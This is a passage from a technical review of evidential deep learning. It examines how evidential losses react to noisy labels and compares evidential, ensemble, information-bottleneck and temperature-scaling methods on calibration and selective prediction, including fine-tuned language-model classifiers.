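Zhao and colleagues also proposed training a network to have high dissonance on ambiguous images. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they took the ten most similar images, treated their labels as evidence and calculated the dissonance. The 500 images with the highest scores formed a "boundary" set, and an extra term in the loss rewarded dissonance on them. With noisy labels, this set would also include clear images whose neighbours have wrong labels. This might help find suspect regions of a dataset, but it would train the network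 to be undecided about images that aren't ambiguous.

### The cost of one wrong label

The loss that Sensoy and colleagues introduced reacts to noise very differently, because its penalty first removes the evidence for the recorded class. Suppose that a network has 40 units of evidence for the true class and none for the other nine. If the recorded label is correct, the squared-error term is 0.042 and the penalty is zero. The table shows what happens if the recorded label is one of the other classes:

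| Evidence for the true class | Expected squared error | Expected cross-entropy | Penalty at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 2.83 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 3.55 | 5.2 |
| 40 | 1.64 | 4.48 | 13.4 |
| 400 | 1.95 | 6.59 | 32.3 |

The squared error can't exceed 2, however confidently the network contradicts the label. The expected cross-entropy has no upper limit, but it grows slowly. The penalty also has no upper limit and is by far the largest term. It is meant to remove misleading evidence, and it counts all evidence for classes other than the recorded one as misleading, including evidence for the true class when the label is wrong.

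At 40 units, one more unit of correct evidence raises the squared error by about 0.006, the expected cross-entropy by 0.020 and the penalty by 0.18. The increase in the penalty is 28 times the increase in the squared error. Adding the penalty at full weight to the expected cross-entropy, as Grefsrud and colleagues did to train their network, gives a total loss of 17.9 on this example.

Belief matching doesn't have this problem in the same form, because its penalty applies to the whole Dirichlet. For this prediction, the penalty before multiplication by λ is 13.4 whether the label is right or wrong, so noise doesn't change belief matching's S.

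The population optimum of Sensoy and colleagues' loss in the ten-class example has to be found numerically. With clean labels, vacuity falls to zero, as it does with two classes. With 40% symmetric noise and the penalty at full weight, the optimum has only about 0.22 units of evidence for the true class and almost none for the others. Vacuity is 0.98, and the mean probability of the true class is 0.12. The true class still ranks first, but by so little that a trained network could easily rank another class above it.

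The same noise leaves vacuity at 0.09 under one evidential loss and raises it from 0 to 0.98 under another. Data is unlimited in both cases, so neither result reflects a lack of data.

With a finite training set, a network can avoid the penalty by memorising the recorded labels, because the penalty applies only to evidence for other classes. On a mislabelled example, the penalty therefore favours either giving no evidence at all or fitting the wrong label. Its timing may make this worse, because in the original schedule it reaches full weight in the tenth epoch, when a network may have learned the true classes of many mislabelled images but not yet memorised their recorded labels.

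Squared error without the penalty is safer because one wrong label can add only a limited amount to the loss. But the mean that minimises the expected squared error is still η̃, and a flexible network can still memorise wrong labels.

A smaller penalty weight reduces the damage, and some newer methods replace the penalty. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) derives its objective from variational inference, a standard way of approximating Bayesian updating. This objective and a modified output layer together keep the evidence for every class, including the recorded one, from growing too large. The recorded label therefore no longer gets special treatment, but the method was built for clean data and still needs testing on wrong labels.

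### Sorting examples by the size of the loss

*EvidentialMix*, which handles ordinary label errors and open-set noise together, uses the bounded loss. DivideMix relabels the examples it treats as mislabelled, which can't work for an open-set example such as the tractor labelled "horse".

*EvidentialMix* (Sachdeva, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2020) uses an evidential network to sort the examples into three groups. The groups probably differ in their squared-error loss, which the paper uses without the penalty. An example with 40 units of evidence for its recorded class has a loss of 0.04, one with no evidence for any class has a loss of 0.98, and one with 40 units for a different class has a loss of 1.64. If the network is confident about familiar objects and uncertain about tractors, small losses indicate clean labels, large losses indicate wrong ones, and losses in between indicate open-set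 examples.

The procedure trains two networks side by side:

1. After a warm-up on the noisy labels, the evidential network computes its loss on every training example. A mixture of 20 bell curves is fitted to these losses, and each curve is assigned to one of the three groups by its mean.
2. A second network trains by the DivideMix method on the clean and mislabelled groups. The open-set group is left out for that epoch.
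3. The second network suggests new labels for the whole training set, and the evidential network trains on the updated labels before the next round of sorting.

Only the second network makes the final predictions. Sachdeva and colleagues tested the procedure on CIFAR-10 by giving some images wrong labels and replacing others with images from CIFAR-100 or a small-image version of ImageNet. The table gives the final accuracy with replacements from CIFAR-100:

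| Total noise | Share that is open-set | DivideMix | EvidentialMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | All | 88.7% | 91.9% |
| 30% | Half | 90.9% | 94.0% |
| 30% | None | 94.0% | 95.1% |
| 60% | All | 88.7% | 89.4% |
| 60% | Half | 91.5% | 92.8% |
| 60% | None | 94.3% | 94.0% |

EvidentialMix had the highest best-epoch accuracy in 17 of the 20 settings tested. Its advantage was usually larger when more of the noise was open-set, as one would expect if the sorting works. But with 60% noise made up entirely of ImageNet pictures, it finished at 90.9%, behind DivideMix at 92.5%.

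Graphs of the losses show three fairly distinct groups for the evidential network, whereas DivideMix's losses for open-set and mislabelled images overlap. This separation supports the idea behind the method, but it doesn't show how much the evidential loss contributes to accuracy, because EvidentialMix also differs from DivideMix in its 20 curves, its third group and its exchange of labels between two different kinds of network. Sachdeva and colleagues didn't test the same procedure with a softmax network doing the sorting. A softmax network that predicted equal probabilities for tractors would also give them a middling loss.

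The middle group can also contain familiar but difficult images, for which the network has little evidence. Leaving them out may discard rare but valid examples, as other forms of low-loss selection can.

### Adding a constant to softmax

*Dirichlet-Based Prediction Calibration for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from a different weakness of softmax, whose probabilities stay the same when a constant is added to every logit. The paper compares two images with four possible classes and logits of (0, 2, 0, 0) and (−2, 0, −2, −2). Softmax gives the second class a probability of 0.71 for both, although its logit is positive for the first image and zero for the second, where the other logits are negative. Zong and colleagues argue that the second image is more likely to be mislabelled and that a selection method should distinguish the two.

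Their method, DPC, adds a constant γ to each exponential before dividing by the total:

p_k = (exp(z_k) + γ) / Σ (exp(z_j) + γ)

They recommend γ = 10/K. The probability of the second class then becomes 0.49 and 0.31 for the two images above. With ten classes, γ is 1, and the formula is the mean of an evidential network with an exponential output. With 100 classes, γ is 0.1, which matches the smaller constant that worked well in R-EDL.

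DPC trains this output with the log marginal likelihood and a much weaker version of the usual penalty. It multiplies the penalty by 0.5 and divides it by the number of classes, which gives a weight of 0.05 with ten classes. For the wrong label in the earlier example, the penalty shrinks from 13.4 to 0.67, less than the marginal-likelihood term of 3.91.

DPC separates clean from mislabelled examples by their margin rather than their loss. The margin is the logit of the recorded class minus the highest other logit. Examples with large margins keep their labels, and the rest count as unlabelled, much as in DivideMix. The network has two output layers, one for each kind of example.

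With nominal symmetric noise of 50%, DPC reached 95.2% on CIFAR-10 and 76.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 94.4% and 74.2% for DivideMix. With 80% noise, DPC reached 93.5% and 63.0%, compared with 92.9% and 59.6%. On human labels, DPC scored 93.8% on CIFAR-10N Worst and 71.4% on CIFAR-100N, while DivideMix scored 92.6% and 71.1%. Zong and colleagues took the DivideMix results from earlier papers, so small differences in set-up could explain part of these gaps.

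### What the evidential loss adds

Ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time, give a better idea of what the loss contributes. Zong and colleagues ran DPC without the evidential loss. They also added the loss to UniCon, another method for selecting clean examples, which uses stronger image augmentation. The table gives accuracy at the end of training under symmetric noise:

| Dataset and nominal noise | DPC without the evidential loss | Full DPC | UniCon | UniCon with the evidential loss |
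|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 96.0% | 96.1% | 93.4% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 94.7% | 95.2% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% | 93.0% | 93.5% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 78.6% | 79.4% | 77.0% | 77.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 75.1% | 76.5% | 75.9% | 76.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 80% | 60.0% | 63.0% | 64.1% | 64.4% |

Within DPC, the evidential loss raises accuracy by 0.1 to 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 to 3.0 points on CIFAR-100. At 50% noise, this gain is about 60% of DPC's lead over DivideMix on each dataset. In UniCon, the loss changes accuracy by −0.1 to 0.8 points. The gains at 20% noise on CIFAR-10 deserve some caution, because UniCon scored 93.4% when Zong and colleagues reran it, compared with its published 96.0%.

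The loss therefore seems to help a little, mostly when there are many classes and many errors. Both methods work well without it, so it isn't the main reason they resist noise.

The choice of selection score matters at least as much. When Zong and colleagues sorted examples by loss instead of by margin, accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 80% noise fell from 63.0% to 57.1%, which is lower than the accuracy without the evidential loss. They found that the penalty fluctuated so much that the loss became unreliable for selecting examples. This fits the calculation above, in which the penalty on a wrong label depends strongly on how much evidence the network has for other classes.

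### Transition matrices and reweighting

Other methods combine evidential losses with older ways of handling noise, such as transition matrices. *Trusted Multi-view Learning under Noisy Supervision* (2024) does this for data with several "views" of each object, such as an image and a caption. An evidential network for each view produces beliefs about the true class. A transition matrix then converts these into beliefs about the noisy label, and the loss compares the converted beliefs with the noisy label in the data.

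This is the evidential counterpart of forward correction. In the ten-class example, multiplying evidence of (100, 0, …) by the transposed transition matrix gives (60, 4.4, …), which equals the evidence at the optimum of belief matching under noisy labels. The network can therefore keep its clean prediction, with a mean of 0.92 for the true class, and still match the noisy labels. Like forward correction, this method needs a good estimate of the matrix and doesn't prevent memorisation by itself.

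*Prompt and Refinement* (2026) uses evidential uncertainty to reweight the loss when training a detector for small targets in infrared images. Pixels with less evidence, and so higher uncertainty, count for less. Early in training, this could reduce the influence of doubtful annotations. Later it may fail, because a network that has memorised a wrong label outputs strong evidence for it. A prediction can also have high total evidence and still contradict the label.

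*Evidential Deep Partial Label Learning to Quantify Disambiguation Uncertainty* (2026) lets annotators give each training example a set of candidate labels instead of a single one. An annotator who can't decide between "man" and "flatfish" can keep both. The loss is a weighted average of the expected cross-entropy over the candidates. This requires data collected with candidate sets, and much of the difficulty becomes how to set the weights.

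### One-hot labels on ambiguous inputs

Several methods address the related problem of ambiguous inputs with one-hot labels. For example, a digit halfway between a 7 and a 9 may be labeled 9. That label isn't necessarily wrong, but training treats it as certain.

I-EDL, a 2023 method, weights the squared error for each class k by ψ′(α_k), the derivative of the digamma function. This weight comes from the Dirichlet's Fisher information, which measures how much an observation reveals about a parameter. The weight is 1.64 for a class with no evidence and 0.025 for a class with 40 units of evidence, so training concentrates on classes with little evidence.

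In the earlier example, this weighting greatly reduces the pressure to remove the correct evidence, because the error on the true class gets a weight of only 0.025. The pressure to add evidence for the wrong label remains, because the recorded class has no evidence and its error gets a weight of 1.64.

Li, Chen and Yue (2025), in *Vicinal Label Supervision for Reliable Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation*, replace each one-hot label with a distribution smoothed over its neighbourhood. They argue that one-hot labels hide ambiguity and push the Dirichlet towards a single point. They report better results than standard evidential training on synthetic data, on shifted images and in detecting unfamiliar inputs.

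A version of such a loss appears in *Geometric Topology for Multi-Site Uncertainty Aware Prediction of Body Mass Index* (2026). It blends random pairs of inputs and, in the same proportion, their labels. The proportion comes from a Beta(10, 10) distribution, so it is usually between 0.3 and 0.7. The loss is the expected cross-entropy with the blended label ỹ:

Σ ỹ_k (ψ(S) − ψ(α_k))

Soft labels weaken the push towards a single point but don't remove it. With two classes and a label of (0.5, 0.5), parameters of (5, 5) give a loss of 0.746 and parameters of (50, 50) give 0.698. More evidence still lowers the loss, though the loss can never fall below 0.693. Limiting the total evidence would require an additional measure such as a penalty or early stopping.

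Smoothing over neighbours could also make wrong labels harder to memorise. In the ten-class example, if an image's neighbours share its true class, averaging many of their labels gives roughly η̃, which puts 0.6 on the true class. That is a much better target than a one-hot wrong label, but it still contains the noise.

### A Dirichlet with several peaks

Yoon and Kim (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, blame the Dirichlet itself. A digit that is either a 7 or a 9 calls for a distribution with one peak near each class, which an ordinary evidential network can't produce. Their method predicts a flexible Dirichlet, a weighted mixture of K Dirichlet distributions:

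w_1 Dir(α + τ on class 1) + … + w_K Dir(α + τ on class K)

All the components share the parameters α, and component k adds an extra amount τ to class k. The network predicts τ and the weights w_k for each input. The loss is the expected squared error plus the squared distance between the weights and the one-hot label, with no penalty on evidence.

They tested it on Dirty-MNIST, in which half of the 120,000 training images are ordinary digits and half are artificial, ambiguous ones. Ambiguous digits make up six sevenths of the test set, which limits the accuracy that any method can reach. The last column shows how well each method's uncertainty score separated digits from the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST:

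| Method | Accuracy | AUROC for clothing images |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 83.9% | 0.893 |
| Original evidential method | 77.4% | 0.615 |
| I-EDL (Fisher weighting) | 83.5% | 0.687 |
| R-EDL | 83.4% | 0.595 |
| Flexible evidential method | 84.3% | 0.985 |

The original evidential method did worse than softmax on both measures, and its accuracy varied by almost 6 points between runs. It gave high vacuity to many ambiguous digits as well as to clothes, so the scores for the two kinds of image overlapped. Fisher weighting fixed the accuracy problem but not the detection problem.

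Yoon and Kim attribute the overlap to the shape of the Dirichlet. The penalty could also explain it, since it lowers the total evidence wherever labels conflict, and an ablation suggests that the shape matters less than they propose. The ablation reduces the flexible distribution to an ordinary Dirichlet by setting τ to 1 and each w_k to α_k/S. The restricted network still reached 83.3% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for the original method and 84.3% for the full one. Its AUPR for clothes was 97.9, compared with 92.2 for the original method and 99.8 for the full one. Most of the gain therefore came from other changes, which include dropping the penalty, using an exponential output and limiting how sharply the network's outputs can change with its inputs.

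A further test supports this. When Yoon and Kim replaced their extra term with a KL penalty on CIFAR-10, average accuracy fell from 91.2% to 34.6%, with very large differences between runs.

The loss doesn't favour several peaks either, because any spread around a given mean raises the expected squared error. The separate peaks that Yoon and Kim observed for ambiguous digits must therefore come from the network's structure or from limited training. They also found that their method's epistemic uncertainty fell steadily as the training set grew from 500 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, while the original method's did not. This is encouraging, but they acknowledge that their method still depends on added regularisation to control epistemic uncertainty.

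### Few direct tests on flipped labels

Few studies appear to compare a plain evidential loss directly with cross-entropy at several rates of flipped labels. Dirty-MNIST contains ambiguous images, not flipped labels, and has only one level of difficulty. The DPC ablation covers three noise rates, but it tests the evidential loss inside a procedure that already removes most wrong labels. Lemghari studies noisy labels with a different design, an evidential layer that outputs belief masses.

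Such a test would need to vary both the penalty weight and the noise rate. On the calculations above, two networks trained on the same wrong labels could have vacuities of 0.09 and 0.98, depending only on the loss. The test would also need to record results throughout training, because either network could later memorise the recorded labels and produce strong evidence for them. Accuracy on clean test labels would show whether penalising evidence for the correct class does any harm beyond lowering confidence.

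## Measured comparisons of cross-entropy and evidential training

Several studies have trained networks with both kinds of loss on the same task with clean labels, but the comparison is easy to bias. A cross-entropy network without temperature scaling is often so overconfident that almost any alternative looks well calibrated by comparison. Evidential networks have more settings, and choosing them on the test data would make the results look better than they are. The choice of score also matters, because calibration error and entropy use only the class probabilities and so don't test vacuity, which the Dirichlet is supposed to add. In the speech-command test, softmax with entropy did at least as well as the evidential variants, but only on familiar words.

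### Two-class data with known probabilities

Grefsrud and colleagues generated artificial data to compare each predicted probability with the true one. Every example is a point in a plane, and only its distance from the centre helps predict its class. In the two main datasets, the classes overlap so much that the best possible classifier would be right only about 74% of the time. The training sets ranged from 250 to 10,000 points.

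The four deep-learning methods were:

- an ensemble of 20 cross-entropy networks
- a similar ensemble in which each network has a deliberate bias towards one class
- a single network with dropout left on for 200 passes
- an evidential network trained with the expected cross-entropy and the usual penalty, at a weight of no more than 0.02

The other two methods were a Gaussian process, which bases its predictions on nearby training points, and a Dirichlet process mixture, which models how the inputs are distributed. The uncertainty score was the standard deviation of the predicted class probability.

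All six methods were reasonably well calibrated on familiar inputs, so the lack of temperature scaling in the cross-entropy networks hardly mattered.

Most training points lay within 20 or 30 of the centre. At distances of 80 and more, the neural networks usually gave one class a probability close to 1, with almost no uncertainty. The evidential network was less extreme on one dataset, where its probabilities scattered around 0.9. The Gaussian process gave a probability of about 0.5 with high uncertainty. The mixture model was also uncertain, although its probability drifted from 0.5 towards 1 as the training set grew.

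Vacuity would probably not have done better than the standard deviation here. The standard deviation is small when the mean is close to 1 or when S is large. But a mean close to 1 requires a large S, because 1 is added to each class's evidence. With two classes, a mean of 0.99 requires an S of at least 100, so vacuity is at most 0.02.

A third dataset distinguishes between the two explanations. Its two classes are identical, so the correct probability is 0.5 everywhere. With a small enough penalty weight, the evidential network was the only deep-learning method that reliably gave 0.5 far from the data, but its standard deviation was still close to zero. At a mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.05 corresponds to an S of 99. Where there was no training data, the output therefore resembled the estimate for a coin tossed about a hundred times.

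More training data also raised the evidential network's average uncertainty on familiar inputs, which it should not do. The average uncertainty of the other methods fell or stayed the same. This may be because a network trained on few examples can fit individual labels and so output a lot of evidence, and fitting them becomes harder as the dataset grows.

Grefsrud and colleagues searched over learning rate, weight decay, network size and one setting specific to each method. They chose settings by accuracy and calibration on familiar validation data, so they did not tune the evidential network to detect unfamiliar inputs. Some other settings gave higher uncertainty far from the data, but mostly in networks that did worse on familiar inputs. Replacing ReLU with tanh, a bounded function, sometimes helped, but the evidential network's estimates then varied wildly with direction.

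### An information bottleneck for language models

Fine-tuning a language model on a small dataset often makes it overconfident. Li, Rügamer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning* that evidential training has a similar problem, because the usual penalty doesn't limit the evidence for the recorded label.

Their method, IB-EDL, adds an information bottleneck, which encourages a network to keep the information that predicts the label and discard the rest. For a multiple-choice question, it works as follows:

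1. For each answer option k, the last layer outputs a mean μ_k and a spread σ_k instead of a single logit.
2. Training draws 20 sets of logits from bell curves with these means and spreads. Softplus and the added 1 turn each set into Dirichlet parameters, as usual.
3. The loss is the expected squared error, averaged over the 20 draws, plus β times the penalty below.
4. At test time, the method averages 20 draws of the logits and computes one Dirichlet from the result.

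The penalty is

½ Σ (μ_k² + σ_k² − 1 − 2 log σ_k)

This is the KL divergence from a standard normal distribution to the predicted one. Its average over inputs is an upper bound on the information the logits carry about the input.

The penalty grows with the square of μ_k, so it strongly discourages large evidence. With four options, if the three wrong ones have μ = 0, each has evidence of 0.69. The correct option then needs evidence of about 45, and so a μ of about 45, to reach a mean probability of 0.9. That adds about 1,000 to the penalty, whereas the squared error can't exceed 2. β therefore has to be very small for the network to make confident predictions. The penalty also pulls very negative logits back towards zero, which should help with the vanishing gradients that stall evidential training.

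Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA on six multiple-choice datasets, with three runs per method. Each cell gives ECE, with accuracy in brackets:

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ensemble | Plain evidential | IB-EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 30.1% (68.0%) | 28.3% (67.5%) | 14.3% (66.8%) | 6.4% (68.2%) |
| ARC-Easy | 13.7% (85.1%) | 12.6% (85.2%) | 8.9% (84.6%) | 2.6% (85.7%) |
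| OpenBookQA | 17.8% (79.9%) | 15.2% (79.7%) | 9.1% (79.8%) | 5.8% (80.2%) |
| CommonsenseQA | 19.1% (78.7%) | 17.8% (78.8%) | 9.7% (79.0%) | 4.9% (78.6%) |
| SciQ | 6.9% (91.3%) | 6.8% (90.8%) | 18.7% (90.1%) | 5.0% (91.1%) |
| RACE | 9.6% (81.3%) | 9.5% (81.3%) | 7.5% (81.0%) | 4.0% (81.8%) |

IB-EDL had the lowest ECE on every dataset, and its accuracy was within 0.6 points of ordinary fine-tuning's. The ensemble barely improved calibration. R-EDL, the variant with a smaller added constant, had an ECE between 4.5% and 7.1% on five datasets but 15.3% on ARC-Challenge.

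Plain evidential training improved calibration on five datasets but made it much worse on SciQ, where ECE was 18.7 points. Overconfidence can add no more to ECE than the error rate, which was 9.9%, so at least 8.8 of those points must come from underconfidence. Evidential training can therefore go wrong in ways other than producing too much evidence.

### The same comparison with temperature scaling

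None of the baselines that Li and colleagues list uses temperature scaling. Akturk, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos*, added it when they tested IB-EDL on a different model, Qwen2 7B. Two of the IB-EDL paper's authors also worked on this study. The table gives ECE, averaged over five runs:

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | With temperature scaling | Ensemble of two | IB-EDL |
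|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 13.1% | 4.4% | 10.1% | 4.9% |
| ARC-Easy | 4.7% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 9.6% | 4.1% | 7.1% | 9.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 14.4% | 3.5% | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| SciQ | 4.8% | 3.1% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| RACE | 5.6% | 2.7% | 5.2% | 3.8% |

Temperature scaling beat IB-EDL on five of the six datasets, although the differences on ARC-Challenge and SciQ are smaller than the variation between runs. Its test cross-entropy was also lower on five datasets and almost the same on RACE. The two methods had similar accuracy. Much of IB-EDL's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning therefore seems to come from correcting the scale of the logits, which temperature scaling can also do with a single number fitted after training.

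The ordinary model's logits were too large. On CommonsenseQA, the correct answer's logit exceeded the highest logit among the other answers by a median of 22, which puts the correct answer's probability within a billionth of 1. The average loss was 0.003 on questions the model got right and 17.7 on those it got wrong.

IB-EDL mostly avoids this problem during training. Fitting a temperature to its outputs afterwards changed the test cross-entropy by at most 0.014. Its high ECE on OpenBookQA probably reflects underconfidence. Ordinary fine-tuning had nearly the same ECE there but a cross-entropy of 0.99, compared with 0.37 for IB-EDL.

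IB-EDL also requires a choice of β, and choosing it on test results would make the method look better than it is.

Both tables cover only the mean class probabilities, not vacuity. *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) describes the usual test of vacuity, which measures how well vacuity separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Good calibration after temperature scaling doesn't show that softmax would match vacuity on that test. Llama 2 and Qwen2 are also old and small by current standards, and Akturk and colleagues note that they did not test the largest models.

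### A Dirichlet fitted to 50 networks

Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, get a Dirichlet without an evidential loss. They train 50 networks with cross-entropy from different random starts and collect their softmax outputs for each input. If class k has an average probability m_k with variance v_k across the networks, matching these to the formulas for a Dirichlet gives

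S = m_k(1 − m_k)/v_k − 1

The method estimates S separately for each class, averages the estimates, and sets α_k = m_k S. For example, if the networks give a class an average probability of 0.7, S is 20 when the standard deviation is 0.1 and 83 when it is 0.05. S measures how closely the networks agree, so it can be high even when they agree on a wrong answer.

A more elaborate fit by maximum likelihood brought no consistent benefit and often raised the cross-entropy on test data.

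Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki tested selective prediction on DermaMNIST, a set of about 10,000 skin images in seven classes. All the networks were 18-layer residual networks pretrained on ImageNet. The uncertainty score was the total variance of the Dirichlet, which depends on both the class probabilities and S. They set each threshold on a separate calibration set, aiming for a 10% error rate among the accepted predictions:

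| Method | Accuracy on all images | Cross-entropy | Share accepted | Accuracy on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, expected cross-entropy | 76.1% | 1.71 | 63.3% | 91.3% |
| Evidential, squared error with exponential output | 75.2% | 0.72 | 55.8% | 91.4% |
| Dirichlet fitted to 50 networks | 79.7% | 0.56 | 70.0% | 89.9% |

The fitted Dirichlet accepted the most of the 1,002 test images, 630 with a correct prediction and 71 with a wrong one. The evidential network trained with expected cross-entropy accepted 579 with a correct prediction and 55 with a wrong one. Part of the fitted Dirichlet's gain in coverage therefore came from accepting more wrong predictions, and its error rate on accepted images was higher (10.1% versus 8.7%).

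Averaging 50 networks could explain much of the remaining advantage. The mean of the fitted Dirichlet equals the ensemble's average prediction, so an ordinary ensemble would have the same accuracy and cross-entropy. Only the ranking by variance is new, and the study doesn't compare it with ranking by the entropy of the average prediction.

Comparing a single evidential network with a single cross-entropy network is fairer. When Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki evaluated 50 cross-entropy networks separately on a medical dataset, the share accepted at the same target ranged from 56.4% to 69.3%. The dataset was probably DermaMNIST, in which case one evidential network falls within this range and the other just below it.

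The evidential networks probably also did worse because of how they were chosen. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki tried six configurations and picked two with contrasting calibration for this test, but those two had the lowest accuracy of the six on DermaMNIST. They reported no temperature scaling for the cross-entropy networks, but trained them for 20 epochs instead of 30, partly to limit overconfidence.

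### How stable is evidential training?

No configuration was best on all four datasets that Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki used. The exponential output was the best calibrated on DermaMNIST but the worst on CIFAR-100, where 18.2% of its incorrect predictions had a confidence above 0.8, compared with 5.3% for a version with softplus, squared error and no added 1. Such differences were often not visible in the accuracy results.

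On CIFAR-100, a network trained from scratch learned normally when the penalty was phased in gradually. Without the phase-in, accuracy fell to 1%, the level of random guessing, and the average S rose to about 10 million. This is surprising because the penalty should favour a small S.

As in Pandey and colleagues' tests, the failed network's ECE was misleadingly low, at 0.25% compared with 7.5% for the successful network. Vacuity would have been just as misleading. With 100 classes and an S of 10 million, it is 0.00001, which would normally indicate overwhelming evidence.

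Evidential training also did poorly at a larger scale. *probly* includes a benchmark of uncertainty methods on ImageNet, using a 50-layer residual network and three runs per method. In selective prediction, scored by total uncertainty, the evidential network and the posterior network both did worse than an ordinary single network. Both were also among the worst at detecting images very different from ImageNet's, using epistemic uncertainty as the score. An ensemble clearly beat the single network on that task. Given how much the settings matter, a different penalty schedule might improve the evidential results, but the benchmark does not support using evidential training as a safe default.

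### Computing cost and tuning

Evidential training is attractive partly because a prediction takes only one pass through one network. The table compares the methods as the studies used them:

| Method | Networks to train | Passes per prediction | Main added settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | Temperature, fitted on validation data |
| Evidential network | 1 | 1 | Output function, added constant, data term, penalty weight and schedule |
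| IB-EDL | 1 | 1, plus 20 draws after the last layer | β, number of draws |
| Dropout (Grefsrud and colleagues) | 1 | 200 | Dropout rate, number of passes |
| Ensemble (Grefsrud and colleagues) | 20 | 20 | Number of networks |
| Fitted Dirichlet (Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki) | 50 | 50 | Number of networks |

The 20 draws in IB-EDL take little compute because they don't repeat the pass through the language model. Li and colleagues report a total overhead below 2%.

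Some methods in the table used more networks or dropout passes than necessary. Grefsrud and colleagues found no significant difference between ensembles of 5 and 50 networks, or between 50 and 500 dropout passes. The fitted Dirichlet did benefit from more networks, but training its 50 networks took 1,000 epochs in total, compared with 30 for one evidential network.

Tuning can cancel much of the evidential method's advantage over an ensemble in training compute. Trying six configurations means training six networks, which is more than a small ensemble needs. Grefsrud and colleagues also trained their evidential network 20 times and kept the run with the lowest validation loss. The evidential method still needs less compute than an ensemble at prediction time, but temperature scaling gives the same reduction with much less tuning.

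Akturk and colleagues suggest adding a second, smaller language model when a little more computation is acceptable. Their method, Duo, fine-tunes both models with cross-entropy and adds their logits, using two weights fitted on validation data. With Qwen2 7B and Qwen2 1.5B, Duo had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on five of the six datasets and used about 22% more computation per prediction than the large model alone. A few hundred labelled examples were usually enough to fit the weights. BLoB, a Bayesian form of LoRA, had the lowest ECE on four datasets, but on CommonsenseQA it used about eight times as much computation as Duo.
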